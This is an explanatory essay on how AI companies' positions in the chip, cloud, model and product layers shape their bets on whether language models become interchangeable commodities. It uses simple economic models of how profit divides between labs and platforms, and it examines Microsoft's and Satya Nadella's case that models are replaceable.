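# How AI companies' assets shape their bets on whether models become commodities

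## Who sells what in the AI business

At the end of 2026, most of the artificial intelligence business is based on large language models, which are programs that produce text, computer code or other output in reply to a request. Some companies build the models, some supply the chips and data centres that the models run on, and some put the models inside products such as office software. The largest companies do several of these things. Companies disagree about whether models will become a commodity, as cheap and interchangeable as petrol from neighbouring filling stations, or the best ones will stay scarce and expensive. Cheap models would help some sellers and hurt others, so the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each company sells and who pays for it.

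### The layers, from the bottom up

People in the industry picture the AI business as a stack in which each layer buys from the one below. In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), lists energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. The policy brief *Unpacking the AI supply chain* also has five layers, but begins with hardware and cloud computing. Electricity can be counted as a running cost of the data centre instead of a separate layer. Huang's top layer, applications, is worth splitting in two because the software that runs a model and the product that a customer buys can come from different companies.

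Chips are the bottom layer of the AI business. Language models need an enormous number of simultaneous calculations, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do well. Nvidia designs GPUs and earns its money by selling hardware, so it gets paid whatever the buyer later does with the chip. Chips and related gear make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus that the AI company Anthropic filed before its stock-market listing.

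Cloud platforms rent out computing power from data centres and sell access to many developers' models. Javaid Sofi, writing in the University of Chicago's *ProMarket*, puts Amazon Web Services' share of the cloud market at about 28%, Microsoft Azure's at 21% and Google's at 14%. Customers pay for the computing they use or reserve capacity years ahead, and AI developers reserve a great deal. Anthropic's prospectus lists seven contracts for computing and equipment, worth $630 billion in all, and Tully reports that Anthropic must pay about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity.

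Cloud platforms also sell AI models, including those of other developers. Microsoft's catalogue, Foundry, holds more than 11,000 models from Microsoft and outside developers. The platform can keep a share of the revenue. In 2025, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar Anthropic took in through their clouds, according to a Reuters estimate cited by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

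Anthropic and OpenAI started in the model layer. Both are independent labs, whose main business is their own models and the products built on them. Training a model is a large cost that comes before any sale. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and it is usually sold by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens (the text that goes in) and $40 per million output tokens (the text that comes out). The price table in Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also lists a faster mode at twice the price, and a lower price of $0.20 per million tokens for reusing text that Anthropic has stored from an earlier request.

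Some developers give away open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run, subject to the licence. A company that runs such a model on its own machines may owe the developer nothing, but the developer can still earn money by running the model for customers who don't want to run it themselves. Moonshot, a Chinese lab that publishes open-weight models, does this through an API, a connection that customers pay to use so that their software can send requests to a model and receive answers. *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), a survey of AI companies' revenues published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts Moonshot's annual revenue at $200 million to $300 million, with over 70% coming from the API.

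A bare model only returns output. To do a job with many steps, it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and runs it as an agent. The harness passes the model a task, carries out the action the model proposes (such as opening a file or running a search), feeds back the result, and repeats this until the task is finished. Often a system also has a router, which is software that sends each task to one of several models based on difficulty or price. Sellers usually include the harness in the price of something else, such as tokens or a subscription. Microsoft bills heavier agent work in its own unit, the Copilot Credit, which costs one cent. The number of credits a task uses depends on the model, the running time, the amount of background material and the actions the system takes (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default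 For Copilot Business*).

Finished products, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, sit at the top. Businesses mostly pay a fixed monthly price per user for these. Consumer products can also make money from advertising, the main source of revenue for Google and Meta, or from commissions. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has 200 million daily users in China, earns mainly from commissions on shopping inside the app. According to 凤凰网, those commissions bring in less than a million yuan a day, while computing costs are tens of millions.

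A company's layer in the AI stack depends on what its customers are paying for, regardless of how it charges them. Arvind Narayanan and Kapur point out in *Up the Stack*, an essay on who will profit from AI, that a seller at any layer can charge by the token. For example, a programmer who uses Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code may pay by the token and still be buying a product.

### One request, from the lawyer to the chip

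Suppose a lawyer has a contract of 15,000 words on the screen and asks Copilot for a one-page summary.

The law firm has already paid for its Copilot licence, which costs $30 per user per month. Microsoft counts summarising a document among the everyday tasks the licence covers, so this request adds nothing to the bill. The firm doesn't need Microsoft's other office software either. As of early December 2026, Microsoft sells the business version of Copilot without a Microsoft 365 subscription, Hale (2026) reports in *Microsoft will now sell business Copilot without you needing a Microsoft 365*.

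Copilot's software then combines the text of the contract, the lawyer's question and Microsoft's standing instructions. A router called Auto chooses a model based on accuracy, speed and cost. Users can also choose a model themselves from a menu that Millward says includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. No outside company earns anything at this step, because Microsoft owns the harness and the router.

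If Copilot uses one of Microsoft's own models, Microsoft keeps the money for the inference. If it uses one of Anthropic's, Microsoft owes Anthropic for the tokens. Large buyers negotiate their own terms, but list prices give a sense of scale. At a common rule of thumb of four tokens to three English words, the contract is about 20,000 tokens and the summary about 700. Claude Opus 5.5, the model that Anthropic recommends for most office work, lists at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The contract therefore costs 8 cents and the summary 1.4 cents, for a total of a little over 9 cents. This is probably on the high side because Sonnet 5 is a smaller model, although any reasoning that a model writes out before its answer would add to the output. At that price, a $30 licence covers about 320 summaries a month. Microsoft would lose money on a lawyer who wanted more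 than that, and would keep most of the fee from one who rarely used Copilot.

Anthropic in turn rents most of its computing from cloud companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That is about 15 cents of each dollar. At that average rate, between one and two cents of the lawyer's 9 would go on computing, and if the machine is in one of Microsoft's data centres, some of Microsoft's payment comes back to it as rent.

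Nvidia made its money when it sold the GPUs, so it earns nothing from this summary. The data centre's owner recovers the cost of the GPUs and electricity through the rent.

The flow of money depends on the task and the product. If the lawyer asked Copilot to turn weeks of emails and files into a briefing document, a spreadsheet and a presentation, the job could use up to 700 credits, and the firm would pay up to $7 on top of the licence. If the firm bought Claude directly, at $20 per user per month, Anthropic would collect both the subscription and the value of the model, and Microsoft would get at most some rent.

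### The main companies by layer

Most of the companies work in more than one layer. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026) describes Google as the only company native to every layer. The table lists only each company's main layers.

| Company | Main layers | What it sells there | How it mostly charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | GPUs; also publishes open-weight models | Hardware sales |
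| Amazon | Cloud, models | Amazon Web Services, its own and other developers' models | Rented computing, price per token, commission |
| Microsoft | Cloud, models, harnesses, products | Azure, Foundry, its own models, Copilot | Rented computing, subscription per user, credits |
| Google | All | Its own chips, Google Cloud, Gemini models, search and office software | Advertising, rented computing, subscriptions, price per token |
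| Meta | Models, products | Muse models, social networks | Advertising; price per token for developers |
| OpenAI | Models, harnesses, products | GPT models, Codex, ChatGPT | Subscriptions, price per token |
| Anthropic | Models, harnesses, products | Claude models, Claude Code, the Claude assistant | Price per token, subscriptions |
| Alibaba | Cloud, models | Alibaba Cloud, Qwen models | Rented computing, price per token |
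| Moonshot | Models, products | Open-weight Kimi models, the Kimi assistant | Price per token, subscriptions |
| Mistral | Models, products | Open-weight and closed models, an assistant | Price per token, subscriptions, business contracts |

The two independent labs rely on different sources of revenue. According to Kahn, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, according to Narayanan and Kapur.

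Some companies also own stakes in companies from other rows. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, according to Sofi. Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic, and they also rent computing power to it, resell its models and compete with it.

### What commoditisation means

Commoditisation occurs when rival products become interchangeable, so that sellers compete on price and margins shrink. People use the word loosely to mean falling prices, interchangeable products or thin margins, but each of these can occur without the other two.

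Anthropic's prices have been falling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) set the price of its top model at $10 and $50 per million tokens in June, and the November successor costs 20% less. Opus 5.5 is also 20% cheaper than its predecessor. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reported that Google had scheduled the price of its Gemini 4 Argon to rise from an introductory rate to $4 and $20 on 1 December.

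A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Fable 5.2 at its "High" effort setting cost an average of $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5 at its "Max" setting cost $12.82 for nearly the same score, Franzen reports, although its tokens are half the price of Fable's.

Products are interchangeable when a buyer can change supplier and lose almost nothing. The switching cost is whatever the buyer does lose in money, time or quality. Matching prices are poor evidence that products are interchangeable. Opus 5.5, Meta's Muse Wonder and (since its scheduled price rise) Gemini 4 Argon all list at $4 and $20, but this could mean that buyers treat the three as equivalent or only that the sellers watch each other's prices. Fable 5.2 costs the same from Anthropic, Amazon, Azure and Google, according to the price tracker *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed*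 (2026), but all four are selling the same lab's model, so the matching price doesn't show that different labs' models are interchangeable.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product, which for a lab is mainly the computing for inference. Anthropic's was about 85% in the first half of 2026, and Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the same figure. The cut that cloud marketplaces take does not lower this margin, because Anthropic books it as a marketing expense. Operating margin also subtracts the other costs of running the company. These include the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent in those six months on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, four times what it spent on serving customers. Its operating margin was 10%, an adjusted figure that does not count pay in shares and several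 other charges as costs.

Prices can fall without reducing margins if costs fall proportionally. A lab that sells a million tokens for $10 and spends $2 producing them has a gross margin of 80%. If better chips and software bring the cost down to $1.60 and the lab cuts its price to $8, the margin is still 80%. But the lab now earns $6.40 on each million tokens instead of $8, so it has to sell a quarter more tokens to make the same gross profit.

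A company with a high gross margin can cut prices and keep most of that margin even if its costs barely fall. Anthropic's 85% predates its autumn 2026 price cuts. If it had cut all its prices by 20% in that half-year, with the same sales volume and no cost savings, its gross margin would have been about 82%. But its revenue would have fallen by about $3.3 billion, twice its adjusted operating profit.

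## How cheap models move profit from one company to another

A 20% price cut would have cost Anthropic $3.3 billion, which its customers would have kept. Some of those customers, like Microsoft, put Anthropic's models inside their own products. They could have kept the saving as profit, or used it to lower their own prices and sell more. So besides making the AI business less profitable, cheaper models move profit between companies, and some fairly old economics predicts where it goes.

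Suppose a customer would pay up to 100 for an AI service that checks its contracts. The service needs a frontier model, which costs 10 to run, and a platform, which costs 20. "Platform" here stands for everything around the model, including the cloud hosting, the software and the sales staff. If the customer pays the full 100, that leaves 70 for the lab that owns the model and the company that owns the platform to divide. (The lab has already spent the money to train the model, so training isn't in the 10.)

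### Complements

The model and the platform are complements, products that people use together, so a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote the best-known account of how companies respond to this in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), on his blog *Joel on Software*. In his example, cheaper flights to Miami bring more visitors who need hotel rooms, so a Miami hotel owner wants the airlines to compete as hard as possible. He advises companies to turn their complements into commodities.

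The personal computer is Spolsky's clearest case. IBM built its PC from off-the-shelf parts and published how they connected, so that other firms would make cheap printers and memory cards for it. Microsoft then used a similar strategy to make PCs themselves cheap. It licensed an operating system to IBM but kept the right to license it to others, and went on to supply Compaq and other makers of IBM-compatible machines. The PC makers had to compete on price and their margins shrank, but every machine they sold still needed an operating system.

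The evidence for this principle is a set of stories, and not all of them fit. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software, but Spolsky concedes that its managers may not have known what they were doing. Sun Microsystems made its money selling hardware, yet it promoted Java, a programming language whose programs ran on any maker's machine, which made hardware more interchangeable. The principle describes what a company has reason to want, but companies sometimes do something else.

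Spolsky also thought that some products are much easier to commoditise than others. A hard drive from an IBM computer worked at once in a Dell. But a single different keyboard shortcut kept him from using a browser that was better in every other way. AI companies disagree about whether a language model is more like the hard drive or the browser.

### Why identical products sell at cost

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described what happens when sellers of identical products compete on price. Suppose two labs have equally good models that cost 10 to run, and both charge 40. If one of them drops its price to 39, it wins all the customers, and the extra sales earn it far more than it loses by charging 1 less. The other lab then has the same reason to charge 38. The undercutting stops only at 10, because below that a lab loses money on every sale.

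Surprisingly, two sellers are enough to push the price down to cost, though in many real industries this doesn't happen. Bertrand competition assumes that the products are identical, both sellers have the same costs and enough capacity to serve everyone, and customers see both prices and can switch freely. It also assumes that the sellers never learn to avoid undercutting each other. If one lab could run the same model for 7 while the other's cost stayed at 10, it would charge just under 10, take the whole market and keep almost 3 on each sale.

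At a price of 10, a lab covers the cost of running its model but recovers none of the cost of training it. So Bertrand competition is much worse for labs than the past year's falling prices, which have still left Anthropic with a high gross margin.

In the contract-checking example, the profit goes to whichever layer has no competition. If many labs have equally good models but only one platform can reach the customer, the labs bid the price of a model down to 10. The platform pays that, spends 20 of its own, charges 100 and keeps the remaining 70. If there is instead one frontier model and many equally good platforms, the platforms bid their price down to 20 and the lab keeps the 70. The customer gets the same service at the same price either way.

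### When rivals can copy an invention

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, revised from a 1986 article, David Teece asked why companies that invent something important so often fail to make money from it. One reason is that rivals can copy an invention if neither patents nor secrecy protect it. An invention also needs things like factories, distribution and repair services before it can earn money. Teece calls these complementary assets. Some are generic, like the equipment for making running shoes, and an inventor can rent them from many suppliers. Others are specialised to the invention, which puts their owners in a strong position.

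Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, an X-ray machine that shows cross-sections of the body. The British company EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. The machine was far more complicated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI wasn't set up to provide. Competitors could also take the scanner apart and copy its main features. Two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already had sales and service staff in American hospitals. EMI had lost the lead by 1978. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the scanner. EMI's scanner business had collapsed, and the company had to accept a takeover that same year.

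Teece's argument covers both extreme outcomes in the contract-checking example. An inventor whose invention is well protected from copying, and who needs only generic help, can contract for that help and keep the stronger position. The lab that takes 70 is in this situation. If the invention is easy to copy and an established firm has a monopoly on a specialised asset, all the profit could in principle go to that firm, although Teece thought such complete monopolies were rare. An inventor who relies on a partner also runs the risk that the partner may learn to make the invention itself.

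While an industry is still trying out different designs, production volumes are low and Teece expects complementary assets to matter little. These assets become important once a standard design emerges and companies start to compete on price. If that applies to AI, the labs' good results so far are only weak evidence about who will profit later.

Several economists have applied the argument to AI. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, argue that competition in generative AI depends on whether firms can control the knowledge they produce and whether newcomers need infrastructure that established firms can ration. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, gives the example of a lab whose model helps develop a successful drug. The lab might earn only its ordinary usage fees unless it has negotiated royalties, milestone payments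 or a stake in the business.

### When the substitute is nearly as good

Competing models are rarely identical, so most real cases fall between the two extremes. Suppose there is one platform, one frontier model, and an open-weight model that costs the same 10 to run. With the open-weight model, the service is worth 80 to the customer instead of 100. The platform could ignore the lab, charge 80, spend 30 and keep 50, so it won't accept less than 50 from a deal with the lab. Such a deal yields 70 to divide, so the lab can get at most 20.

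If the open-weight model is much worse and makes the service worth 40, the platform can earn only 10 without the lab, so the lab can get up to 60.

Brandenburger and Stuart, in *Value-Based Business Strategy*, call this limit a firm's "added value", the total value everyone can create together minus what the others could create without that firm. They prove that, under certain conditions, no firm can capture more than its added value.

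| Situation | Lab's profit | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|
| One model, many equal platforms | 70 | 0 |
| Many equal models, one platform | 0 | 70 |
| One platform, substitute worth 80 | 0 to 20 | 50 to 70 |
| One platform, substitute worth 40 | 0 to 60 | 10 to 70 |
| One company owns the model and the platform | 70 in total | (same company) |

The lab's income depends on the gap between its model and the next best one, and not on how good its model is. More exactly, if the service is worth V with the lab's model and W with the substitute, and the two models cost the same to run, the lab can get at most V − W. (If W is below 30, the platform can't use the substitute without losing money, and the limit is simply V − 30.)

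The most a lab can get may therefore fall even when its model gets much better. Suppose both models improve a lot, so that the service is now worth 150 with the frontier model and 145 with the open-weight one. The profit to divide rises from 70 to 120, but the most the lab can get falls from 20 to 5.

A substitute can also lower the lab's limit by being cheap to run. If the open-weight model that makes the service worth 80 costs 4 to run instead of 10, the platform can earn 56 without the lab, and the lab's limit falls to 14.

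The platform can benefit from the open-weight model without using it. With one lab, one platform and no substitute, neither company can earn anything alone. Once the open-weight model exists, the platform is guaranteed 50 even without the lab, so it can threaten to switch while it keeps buying the frontier model. A platform company therefore has a reason to help pay for an open-weight model that its own customers may never run. Azoulay and colleagues similarly conclude that the best hope for open-source AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that uses openness as a weapon against other large companies.

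A company that owns both the frontier model and a platform takes 70 in every situation in the table, because at least one layer always has no equal competitor and the company collects the profit whichever layer earns it. It loses that protection if both layers face competition at once. Suppose an equally good rival platform sells the service with the open-weight model at its cost of 30. The customer would get something worth 80 for 30, a gain of 50. To match that, the company with the frontier model can charge at most 50, which leaves it a profit of 20 and gives the other 50 to the customer.

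Owning both layers can also tie a company to the wrong model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study a merger between a developer and a company that builds products on its technology. The merger removes the fee the product company pays the developer, but it commits the product to the developer's model even if a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. The two companies can earn less profit together than they did separately if experience with a model does little to make it easier to adapt later.

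### More use as well as a bigger share

So far a cheaper model has only changed how the companies divide 70. A lower price also leads people to use models more, which helps the platform more than the lab.

Economists measure the response with price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 1.1, a 10% price cut raises use by about 12%, rather than 11%, because the effect compounds. The lab sells 12% more at 90% of the old price, so its revenue from the model rises by about 1%. The platform, which hasn't cut its own prices, sells 12% more of everything around the model, such as storage, security and software.

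The change may even reduce the lab's gross profit, because the lab has to run the model 12% more often. Gross profit would fall by about 1% if the lab started with Anthropic's gross margin of 85% and its cost per token stayed the same.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run elasticities just above one, in line with the figure of 1.1. But *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, associates a 10% lower price with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. With a response that weak, the lab's revenue would fall by more than 9%. The platform would sell almost nothing extra, but it would still gain from paying less for the model.

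Applying a single model's price elasticity to a platform's sales can also overstate the platform's gain, because some of the new use comes from customers who switched from another model. The lab that cut its price gains those customers, but a platform that sells both models was already serving them.

### What the example leaves out

The example has a single customer, who always pays the full value of the service. Real customers differ, and a seller that raises its price loses some of them. Suppose there are 100 customers, who value the service at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one lab and one platform each set their own price. The French economist Augustin Cournot studied this kind of problem in the 19th century, using the example of copper and zinc, which together make brass. *Competing Complements* (Casadesus-Masanell, Nalebuff and Yoffie, 2007) explains that Cournot found two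 monopolists in this position earn equal profits, even if one has much higher costs than the other.

With costs of 10 and 20, the lab and the platform would each add a markup of about 23. The customer would pay about 77, about 23 customers would buy, and each company would make a profit of about 545. If models become a commodity and the platform can buy one for 10, its best price is 65. It then sells to 35 customers and makes a profit of 1,225, a gain of about 680. In this version, most of that gain, about 545, is profit that the lab used to make, and the other 135 comes from the larger market.

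A company that owned both layers would also charge 65 and make 1,225, more than the two separate companies made between them. Its customers would be better off too. Separate companies set their prices too high because neither considers how its own price reduces the other's sales.

A weak substitute can hurt the platform once there are many customers. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues modelled Microsoft as the only seller of an operating system, with Intel selling good chips and AMD selling worse ones. If the two chips were close in quality, competition lowered chip prices and Microsoft gained. But if AMD's chip was much worse and Microsoft expected to earn a lot from later sales to each new user, Microsoft could earn less than it would with Intel alone. It priced its operating system very low to attract users, which allowed Intel to charge more.

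A lab also loses less to cheap models because its customers differ in how much value they get from AI. In TSE's interview *How should AI be priced?* (2026), the economist Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics says that when a cheap open model enters the market, customers who get little value from AI switch to it, and those who get a lot stay with the premium model. The lab's best response is to cut prices for the customers in the middle, who might otherwise leave or split their work between the two models. It can keep its prices for the most valuable work unchanged.

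The example also assumes that the lab can't reach customers without the platform, but Anthropic and OpenAI both sell directly. Suppose the lab builds its own platform for the same cost of 20, but it's slightly worse, so the service is worth only 90 there. The existing platform still has the open-weight model that makes the service worth 80. The lab and the customer can now create 60 without the existing platform, so that platform can't get more than the 10 it adds. Selling directly greatly weakens the platform but leaves the lab's limit at 20. At least 40 of the 70 goes to the customer, because the two companies now compete for the sale.

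Within these limits, what each company gets depends on bargaining. If the substitute makes the service worth 80, the lab and the platform must agree how to split 20. An even split would give the lab 10 and the platform 60. A lab that urgently needs cash might settle for less, and one that could hold out for months while the platform's customers complained might get nearly all of the 20.

Finally, the example assumes there is enough computing for everyone. Suppose ten customers want the service, but two labs with identical models have only enough chips to serve four each. Neither lab gains by undercutting the other, because it couldn't serve the customers it won. Both can sell all they can produce at a price far above 10. Interchangeable models can stay expensive as long as the shortage lasts, and much of the profit may go to the companies that rent out the computing or sell the chips.

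## Microsoft's case that models are interchangeable

Microsoft rents out computing, so it gains from any shortage of it. It also sells much of the software that ordinary offices use alongside a model. Since late 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued in interviews and essays that customers should treat the model as the replaceable part.

### What Microsoft owns

Azure took in $33.17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, or 36% of Microsoft's revenue. That is more than $130 billion at an annual rate. Microsoft had never before given an exact dollar figure for Azure, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Azure grew 48% over the year, compared with 19% for the whole company, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release.

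Microsoft now reports Azure in the same segment as its office software and server licences. This segment made an operating profit of about $40.6 billion on revenue of $76.8 billion, according to *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026). Windows, Xbox, devices and search together brought in $15.5 billion, 3% less than a year earlier.

Copilot is much smaller than Azure, and Microsoft discloses less about it. On the October earnings call, Nadella said daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter, but he declined to give the number of paid seats. Sofi cites an estimate that Copilot's revenue is $2 billion to $4 billion a year, which is at most about 3% of Azure's.

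Microsoft also owns GitHub, where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub sells a coding agent that competes with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but much of the code that rival agents write also ends up on GitHub, as Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. GitHub can therefore grow whichever lab's model writes the code.

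Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to want models not to become a commodity, because the stake would lose value if they did. The stake was worth about $135 billion after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. But Microsoft owns only part of OpenAI and all of Azure. When competition takes a dollar of profit from OpenAI, Microsoft loses about 27 cents as a shareholder. It comes out ahead if a third of that dollar becomes extra profit at Azure or Copilot.

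### The agreements with OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and Azure became the lab's only cloud supplier. By early 2023 Microsoft had invested about $3 billion, and it then announced another $10 billion. Fortune (2023) wrote that this deal would effectively put Microsoft in control of OpenAI until the lab became profitable and paid the money back with interest. Microsoft was then close to owning both the frontier model and the platform. Customers who wanted OpenAI's models from a large cloud had to use Azure, so Microsoft benefited as long as OpenAI stayed ahead.

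The October 2025 agreement loosened the ties between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032. Nadella told Patel that this right covers everything, including OpenAI's work on chips, except consumer hardware. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure, but OpenAI could run ChatGPT on any cloud. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services. Nadella also said the new terms let Microsoft be open about building its own "superintelligence team". Microsoft still wanted OpenAI to stay ahead of Google, but it was now also preparing to compete with OpenAI.

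Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again in April 2026. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud and gets its products first, Sofi reports, but OpenAI can now sell them through other clouds, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. If OpenAI pulls ahead of its rivals, Azure therefore gains little more than earlier access to its products. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI still rises in value if OpenAI does well. At the trillion-dollar valuation that Nadella has mentioned as possible, a 27% stake would be worth $270 billion.

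Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models expire in 2032, which gives it another reason to want good substitutes. If OpenAI's models are still far ahead then, Microsoft will have to pay what OpenAI asks or sell worse products. It will lose very little if other models are just as good by that time.

### The "winner's curse"

Nadella began his economic argument in the interview with Patel with the router in GitHub Copilot. The customer pays for a subscription, and the router can select the cheapest tokens that are good enough for the task. Nadella said the models are the commodity in that arrangement.

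He also expects that a fairly capable open-source model will always exist. A company with its own data and its own harness can train that model further on its own work and move most of its tasks over to it. A lab may therefore do the hard work of invention and still be "one copy away from that being commoditized", which Nadella called a winner's curse. Economists use the phrase for auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Nadella means that a lab can build the leading model and still be unable to charge extra for it.

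Nadella said that if a lab charges a lot, a company that builds products will use its model for a while and then substitute another. This is the platform's threat from the contract-checking example, where the lab can get at most V − W. He is betting that this gap stays small, provided that several labs keep competing and open models keep them in check. A model that was better than all the others by a "massive distance", he said, would take the whole market.

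In the same interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, offered good evidence against Nadella's view. He pointed out that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen during 2025 from well below 40% to over 60%, even though there were more competitors and more Chinese open models than ever. Nadella didn't dispute the figures but talked instead about Excel, where Microsoft had taught a GPT model to work directly with cells and formulas and not just with a picture of the screen. That explains how Microsoft can add value to a model, but not why a lab's margin would rise despite so many substitutes. Anthropic's margin has since reached about 85%.

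Dwarkesh Patel asked why the work on Excel would matter once a model could use a computer as well as a person. Nadella replied that an agent with direct access to a program's tools needs fewer tokens than one that clicks through it. An agent also needs a computer to run on, storage, an identity, security and a record of what it did. Microsoft already sells these to companies for their staff, and Nadella expects to sell them again for each agent.

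This part of his argument matters as much as the part about models, because if models and everything around them become cheap, customers keep the savings and Microsoft gains nothing.

### A model that a company can take out

In 2026 Nadella began to address the companies that buy AI. On 14 June he posted an essay, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", which drew more than 28 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*.

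The essay starts from a worry that AI models will absorb the expertise of the companies that use them and turn it into a commodity. An accountancy firm whose staff correct a model's tax work every day, for example, may be helping to train its own replacement. Nadella argues that a company should build up AI capability that it makes and owns, which he calls "token capital", alongside the knowledge and judgment of its people.

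Nadella calls the method a learning loop, and the blog post *Microsoft's Satya Nadella* (2026) reproduces most of his description. Staff use an AI system, the company records what worked, and it uses those records to improve the system, which then produces better records. The loop is built around a general-purpose model. Nadella regards the key test of a company's control as whether it can replace this "generalist" without losing the "company veteran" expertise built up around it.

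Nadella also predicts that if a few models capture all the value, "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". He compares this to the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial regions even though the GDP figures looked fine. His prediction implies that even if a few labs could keep their models scarce, governments and voters would eventually stop them from capturing all the value, so this part of his case doesn't depend on models being interchangeable.

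To pass Nadella's test, a company must be able to tell whether the new model is as good as the old one. For this it needs private evaluations, which test models on the company's own work by its own standards. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (June 2026), Nadella called these evaluations perhaps the most important intellectual property a firm creates.

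Suppose a law firm has 500 old contracts in which its lawyers have already marked the problems. It gives model A the unmarked contracts, with the same instructions and tools that its live system uses, and compares the results with the lawyers' marks. Then it does the same with model B. Model A gets 470 contracts right at 40 cents each, and model B gets 465 right at 5 cents each. Model B makes one more mistake per hundred contracts and saves $35 on the same hundred. The firm should therefore switch if an extra mistake costs it less than $35, which may be true of a parking agreement and is certainly false of a merger. (With only 500 contracts, a difference of five could also be chance, so a careful firm would test more.)

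Nadella wants companies to train models on their own work as well as compare finished ones. A company can build a private reinforcement learning environment, a practice version of its work in which a model attempts tasks, is scored and learns from the score. The company then trains and tests every model on the same tasks, and switches when another model does better than the one it uses. When the live system fails at something, the company adds the failure to the tests.

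A private evaluation can also make models look more alike than they are, because it covers only the tasks the company thought to include. If a new frontier model can do something the firm has never tried, such as negotiating a contract, a test of how well models spot problems in contracts won't measure that ability.

### Paying for intelligence twice

Nadella's July 2026 essay, "The Reverse Information Paradox", inverts an idea that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1962. Suppose an inventor wants to sell a chemist the recipe for a cheaper glue. The chemist can't judge the recipe's worth without reading it, but after reading it no longer needs to buy it. PPC Land notes that Arrow used this paradox to help explain why free markets tend to invest too little in invention.

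In Arrow's paradox, the seller risks giving information away. Nadella argues that with AI, the buyer takes that risk. A company pays for a model and also has to share its knowledge, because the model gives useful answers only if the company feeds it documents, corrections and context. To get better answers, the company has to reveal more. The extract in *Reverse Information Paradox by Satya Nadella* contrasts this with older software. When a company bought a copy of Word, Microsoft learned nothing about the contracts the company wrote with it.

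Kanchwala's *'You Pay For Intelligence Twice'* lists Nadella's remedies as control, capability, choice, cost efficiency and continuous learning. Interchangeability falls under choice. According to the news agency ANI's report *Reverse Information Paradox* (2026), Nadella advises companies to keep the software that directs the work separate from any single model. A company that does this can spread its work among several labs, so that none of them sees all of it.

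Nadella's paradox is the weaker of the two because the chemist can't forget the recipe, but a lab can promise in a contract not to train on what its customers send. The customer then has to trust the lab to keep its promise, a more ordinary problem that companies already have with lawyers and consultants. Switching models doesn't solve this problem, since the next lab also has to see the documents.

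### How much intelligence a task is worth

*The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (Nadella, 2026), published in December, gives the most developed version of the argument. It separates the race to build intelligence from the race to use it cheaply, and takes its economics from George Stigler's 1961 work on how long people should search for information.

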